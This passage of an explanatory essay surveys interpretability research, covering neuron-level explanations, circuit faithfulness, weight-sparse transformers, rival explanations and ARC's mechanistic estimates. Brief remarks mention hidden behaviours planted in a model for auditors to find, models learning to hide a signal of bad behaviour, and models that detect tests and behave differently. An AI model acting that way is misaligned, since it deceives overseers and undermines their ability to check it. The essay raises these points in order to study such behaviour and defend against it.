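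Their evidence mostly concerns strong activations. Neurons exert most of their influence through about 6% of their activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and the descriptions also predict these activations best. How much the others matter may depend on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a test of this on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many neurons each model must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table covers the families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

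| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed still rises about 20-fold, to 286,000 for a single token. Nobody can read that many activations. A researcher studying one behaviour would need far fewer, but these figures don't suggest that a model as a whole becomes easier to read as it grows.

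The share in Goodfire's model also depends on whether one counts the shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues kept all of that expert's neurons but excluded them from the 7.8% figure. Counting them raises the share to about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12%.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed unusually selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

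A small average rise in loss can also hide large failures on unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous critic testingthewaters asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. An activation too weak to matter in ordinary prose might matter in one of these. The critic also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Agents with tools for reading activations had failed this test in experiments by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues.

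### What neurons write

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds to the residual stream, whereas most descriptions of neurons cover what activates them. The work was part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, so it also provides evidence from outside Goodfire.

They used the J-lens to put a neuron's output vector into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) had introduced the method to reveal concepts that a model is ready to express. The J stands for Jacobian, a table of gradients that shows how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. Averaging Jacobians over many positions in text gives one matrix per layer, which can turn a vector into a list of related tokens.

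One neuron in layer 28 adds "John" when the model identifies the author of the fourth Gospel, and also when it names John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's output is the same in both cases even though the inputs are unrelated. An automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

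They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This makes circuits easier to follow, since a researcher doesn't have to work out a new interpretation for every layer.

The results depend on how well the lens works. Anthropic reported in October that very noisy gradients from some text positions corrupt the average, and described an improved version that mostly discards those gradients. The lens also covers only part of what a model does. Gurnee and colleagues believe that the concepts a model can put into words sit on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. A neuron that serves only that processing may have an important function that the lens cannot identify.

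A vector may not have one fixed meaning, either. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that made a model do four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task and, when added together, steered towards a third, unrelated one. Hewitt deliberately trained these vectors to behave this way, and neurons' output vectors may behave more simply. But the results show that interpreting a neuron's output vector in isolation could mislead, because its effect may depend on how active the neuron is and on what other neurons add.

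Many neurons help recall each fact, so Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them before the model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap consider facts readable even though no single neuron holds a fact. That may be enough to understand how a model recalls a fact, but removing the fact is harder because the remaining neurons may still supply it.

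In the companion post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons without labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. Trained classifiers have a similar advantage over sparse autoencoders, but neurons, unlike autoencoders, require no dictionary.

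### Circuits made of neurons

Before Cammarata's essay appeared, researchers at Transluce and Stanford had compared neurons with autoencoder features as parts of a circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". They ranked components by their estimated effect, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average activations. The score was

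faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

where m is the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms, and m_none is its value when every component is at its average. If the full model scores 4.0, the circuit 3.8 and the averages 0, faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers then did the reverse, removing the circuit and keeping everything else. If the circuit includes everything that matters, the same formula should now give a result near zero.

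Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are because they used the MLP layer's output. That output is the sum of what all the layer's neurons add to the residual stream, so its individual values don't correspond to neurons. Using the neurons' own activations gave circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features by using a better method of estimating effects. Like attribution graphs, the method holds the attention weights and other non-linear parts of the model fixed, and it needs one backward pass instead of the older method's ten. With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect scores, and neuron circuits were as sparse as autoencoder-feature circuits.

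Although agreement is a simple task, the researchers had to select about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons to get above 80% faithfulness.

They also repeated the Dallas example in Llama. A program found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in Haiku with its transcoder, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made Llama name the capitals of other states. Changing any group except the one for "state" altered the top answer. A single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

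A different model and a different method therefore gave much the same explanation. But people still chose the 23 neurons, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They tried to group and describe such neurons automatically with the ADAG pipeline.

### Where superposition may remain

A model with readable neurons can still have superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds to several concepts. For example, if two neurons represent two concepts as (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), both neurons respond to both concepts, but there is no superposition because two dimensions are enough to give the two concepts orthogonal directions.

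Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream needs compression more because all the neurons pass information through it. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also cites a method for dividing a model's weights into parts, which found fewer active parts than there are neurons. On this view, researchers can study MLP layers one neuron at a time but still need another method for the stream. The interference between virtual weights that Turner, Wu and Batson measured would be consistent with this view.

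Some networks do seem to compute with overlapping codes in their neurons. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) studied networks that evaluate logical expressions, such as "A and B". They found that each feature has its own code spread across several neurons, and that codes share neurons, which makes individual neurons polysemantic. This shows that networks can use such codes, but not how often large language models do.

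### Which method carried the human assumptions

Sparse autoencoders assume that networks store each concept as a direction and that only a few concepts are active at a time, even though they looked like the kind of method Sutton recommends. If Cammarata is right, these assumptions were the human knowledge that Sutton warned against adding, and researchers used a great deal of computation on them. Leiphone reports that the autoencoder features Cammarata examined responded to a range of inputs several times broader than the original neurons did. Arora and colleagues also suspect that the assumptions are unjustified, and recommend getting as far as possible with neurons first.

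Neurons are already part of the model, so nobody has to train them separately or choose how many there should be. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million, by inneratom-ai's figures. At a minute each, one person would need about 11 years to look at them all, compared with 100 years for the live features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary. Agents could do most of the labour of manual analysis by dividing up the neurons and, as Cammarata wants, running experiments in bulk.

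Leiphone suggests that interpretability's own bitter lesson may be that simple methods work. Sutton's lesson would apply here only if running more agents produced better explanations. The simulation score gives agents something definite to improve, and it is closer to what matters than reconstruction error was. But the agents in Khan and colleagues' study sometimes designed tests that could not refute their hypotheses, and running more such tests would not help. Larger models also need more neurons per token, so the work grows as more agents become available. However, the changes that made InceptionV1 readable were meant to help networks learn better, and further changes of that kind might also make future models easier to study.

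People still have to decide which activations are too weak to count, and whether a neuron that responds to "iy" and "do it yourself" is doing one job or two. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% estimate, and the result will depend on the same decisions.

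## Must an explanation end in human understanding?

Every method so far has ended with a person reading something, such as an attention pattern, a feature label or a description of a neuron. Better tools can reduce the reading. But someone who accepts everything Sutton wrote about chess could still argue that no tool will remove it:

1. An explanation is for someone, and it succeeds only if that person understands it.
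2. People decide whether to trust an AI system, so they are the ones who must understand.
3. The amount a person can read and absorb does not grow with computing power.
4. More computing power therefore moves the bottleneck from finding explanations to reading them, without removing it.

Sutton's examples don't settle whether an explanation must end in human understanding, because a chess program can win without anyone understanding its moves. The view that it must fits a common definition. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) follow Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim in defining interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", though they note that not everyone accepts this definition. Steinhardt, who wants to force an assistant's knowledge through a channel people can read, seems to share the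 view. But a definition can't show that safety depends on human understanding, and Madsen and colleagues warn that false explanations can be convincing.

### The length of a full account

Researchers debating a plan to build on sparse autoencoders gave figures for the third step. One of them expected a full explanation of a network's behaviour to be about as long as the network. A 10-terabyte model would then need a 10-terabyte "model manual", or about 10 million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Using concepts that people already have might shorten it a hundredfold. The researcher who proposed the plan replied that people may not need the whole manual. An audit for deception, for example, might require an explanation of only 0.0001% of the network.

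*Moby-Dick* has roughly 210,000 words and takes 14 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The table assumes one person reading 2,000 hours a year.

| What the person reads | Books | Hours | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole manual | 10 million | 140 million | 70,000 years |
| The manual, shortened a hundredfold | 100,000 | 1.4 million | 700 years |
| 0.0001% of the whole manual | 10 | 140 | 3.5 weeks |

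These figures are very rough, and nobody has written such a manual to test them. They suggest that the third step is right about full explanations but may not matter for narrow ones. For the last row, it is hard to know which ten books to read.

Been Kim and co-authors propose that people learn new concepts, which could shorten the manual further. Bricken and colleagues learned one by accident when a puzzling feature turned out to detect base64 that encoded ordinary text. Learning a concept also takes human time, but a person does it only once, so it saves the most reading if the concept appears in many circuits and models.

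### Circuits small enough to read

Researchers could also train networks that need less explanation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes small transformers trained so that nearly all their weights are zero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept across many parts of the network, and a reader has fewer connections to follow.

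Most of the models have eight layers, and all were trained on Python code. Training starts with an ordinary dense network. After each update, a program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number it keeps usually falls over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough.

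The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, another program looks for the smallest part of the network that can do it. The program learns an on-off switch for every node, which can be a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one dimension of the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes it at its average over the training text. The program minimises

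task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

where c is the price of keeping a node. The researchers then compare the smallest circuits that reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes from a sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the model does need them.

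One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in an early layer is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark.

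A circuit with 7 nodes and 4 connections determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head detects a nested list when the average is high enough. In this invented example, each open bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15.

| List | Open brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
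|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and flat | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One (right) |
| Short and nested | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (right) |
| Long and nested | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |

If this account is right, the model should fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers could also make the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. These successful predictions are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size.

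### What the small circuits cost

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about one researcher-day on each, removing unnecessary nodes that the program had left in and testing their descriptions by patching. At that rate, 100 researchers could explain the 10,000 behaviours in the earlier illustration in 20 weeks, compared with 25 years for manual analysis of a large model. But few of a large model's behaviours are as simple as closing a quotation mark.

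Someone also had to choose each task first. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections in total, of which the circuit uses nine, so a researcher might have found it without knowing the task. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts omitted from the simplified account add another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task.

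The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Better software could reduce this, but chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on the units designed for this, and about 60 trillion on the units that can handle scattered weights. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that having to train new models is a downside, but that the team accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

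Weight-sparse models are an awkward case for Sutton's argument. The researchers use computation to reduce the reading humans must do, as his followers would want, but they do it by imposing a structure that makes the models less capable. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both capability and interpretability. However, the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, still describes this as a challenge. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights make sense individually, far more than in a dense comparison model.

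Commenting on Gao's forum post about the work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, such as those for a model's high-level goals. The paper's most relevant suggestion is to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. A second test had a weaker effect. They propose training a bridged sparse model only on an important subject, such as deception or refusal, which would explain just that part of the dense model.

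### Readable circuits that misdescribe the model

A circuit can be small and easy to follow but still misrepresent how the model works. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and largely reproduced the finding that such models have smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man or boy and "when" after one about a woman or girl. The search found one with only about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task of predicting "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task needed more, but not many more.

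In another task, the model completes "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The right pronoun depends on the first name. But the examples always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits followed the wrong rule and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model got such sentences right 81% of the time, so it can't have been using that rule.

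Drori blames the search program and says the results don't count against training sparse models. Part of the problem may also come from setting removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits, but the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes. One reply suggests a stricter test, in which a second program tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which discarded nodes to restore. More computation would then make the test harder to pass, whereas in the original search it only made the circuit smaller.

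### Many explanations of the same behaviour

Drori's searches found different circuits for the same task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations can fit one network. They trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. This can be done in several ways, for example:

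- (A or B) and not (A and B);
- (A and not B) or (B and not A).

The researchers tried every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations such as "and" and "or", for a total of 45,543 explanations. The explanations all give the same answers but differ in their intermediate steps.

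Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not solve the problem. The researchers tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the neurons. In each match, changing a step of the algorithm had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. Both algorithms passed this test, although they describe different computations.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Keeping only the simplest interpretations still left more than one. However, training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Large language models learn a huge number of tasks, so the counts from these tiny networks may not carry over to them.

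Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same network. If people only want to predict or control the network, any explanation that lets them do so might be enough. But Drori's two rules agreed on every example used in the search and disagreed on others, and safety often depends on unfamiliar cases. A person who finds one explanation that makes sense may well stop looking for others. Human understanding therefore can't be the only test of an explanation, even if it is one of the aims. A program that searches for rival explanations could use extra computation to find inputs where they disagree.

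### Leo Gao's defence of full understanding

Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, about three weeks after the sparse-transformer paper. He compares understanding a network to using a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once, and less ambitious methods to adding print statements, where each experiment gives only a little information. Understanding why a safety method works should also help people judge whether it will keep working on future AI systems, which may be very different from today's.

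Gao argues that the field can measure progress even without an exact definition of full understanding. Researchers can replace a network's activations with values predicted from the explanations and check whether the network still works. They can also use causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that the explanation treats as equivalent. According to Gao, every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones and should gradually make them harder. He hopes this will lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, which would then help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2.

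As evidence of progress, he compares the sparse circuits with the indirect-object circuit, which has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each. The sparse circuits use about six channels and neurons to explain behaviours he considers roughly as complex. He acknowledges the comparison is imperfect, because his team built new models that are easier to interpret.

One commenter calls full human understanding "an unattainable goal" because no person could hold all the detail that a large model contains. The commenter argues that taking one question at a time doesn't avoid this, because being certain of an answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes it. Someone who reads only ten books of the manual has the same problem. Even a well-supported answer is difficult to get, because networks contain backup heads and heads that lower the right answer's score. The commenter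 also asks why work that settles for such answers should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic, but likes most of the research that Gao recommends.

Another commenter defends Gao by arguing that when developers use a simple signal of bad behaviour to improve a model, they may teach it to hide the signal, whereas someone who understands the cause of the behaviour could fix it directly. The commenter thinks ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of AI labour, could be enough to reach that understanding, though Gao says full understanding may not be possible. The objection about detail seems right if one person has to understand everything, but it doesn't rule out automated tests of explanations too long for anyone to read.

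### Checking predictions instead of reading

People could read a short summary of an explanation and rely on tests of its predictions. Suppose an AI system explains a model and uses the explanation to predict the model's behavior on 300 randomly chosen inputs. If every prediction is right, people can be 95% confident that the explanation fails on less than about 1% of such inputs, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on the model's size, which considerably weakens the third step of the argument.

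Testing works less well for rare failures. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about 3 million tests. A program could run them if it could tell whether each prediction was right. But the result would apply only to inputs like those tested, and a model that detected the tests might behave differently elsewhere.

### Explanations without a reader

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, wants to estimate a network's failure rate without relying on such samples. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* aims for mathematical explanations instead of ones in natural language. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks released in January 2026, ARC treats an explanation as a "mechanistic estimate" of how well a network performs. The estimate must come from reasoning about the network's structure,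 without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

The simplest example has 10 parameters. It receives two random numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to say which is smaller. Its answer depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive or negative, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that take different values in six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, ARC could show that the answer is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ should be equal but differ by about one part in 2¹¹, which puts the boundary between the two answers slightly in the wrong place. The expected error rate is therefore

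1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 in 13,000

This closely matches the measured rate. The calculation takes only a few operations, whereas an equally accurate estimate from random inputs would take tens of thousands of samples.

ARC judges such an estimate in two ways. One compares its accuracy with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. The other, called surprise accounting, adds up the bits of unexplained coincidence, including those in the explanation itself. For the 10-parameter network, checking the signs and sizes of the parameters adds 14 bits, comparing a₀ with a₁ in four regions adds 4, and their near-equality in the other two adds 22, for a total of 40. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the bits of optimisation used to select it, and thinks that 40 plausibly meets this standard.

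The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has also worked hard on a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out what several neurons do, including one that approximately tracks the largest number so far. They also used the idea to build a more accurate network by hand. ARC still calls the explanation incomplete because it does not yield a good estimate of the original network's accuracy, though many readers would find it satisfying.

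ARC's standard therefore challenges the first step of the argument, since an explanation can succeed without anyone reading it. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* also points out that with a formal definition of an explanation and a way to verify one, finding explanations becomes a search with an objective that is easy to compute. Sutton recommends search towards a clear objective, which circuit analysis lacks. ARC says its approach is "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

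The results so far are limited. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes estimates that clearly beat random sampling for wide networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training gives their weights structure that the estimator must account for. In a personal account of the agenda, one ARC researcher admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to do this and has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

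According to the same account, the eventual goal is to estimate the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is low enough. That would require a mathematical definition of good and bad outcomes, which the researcher considers the most neglected part of the work. People would have to write that definition, decide what probability is acceptable, and satisfy themselves that the estimator is sound. The second step of the argument therefore still holds even if ARC succeeds. But people would be judging a definition and a method, neither of which has to get longer as models grow.
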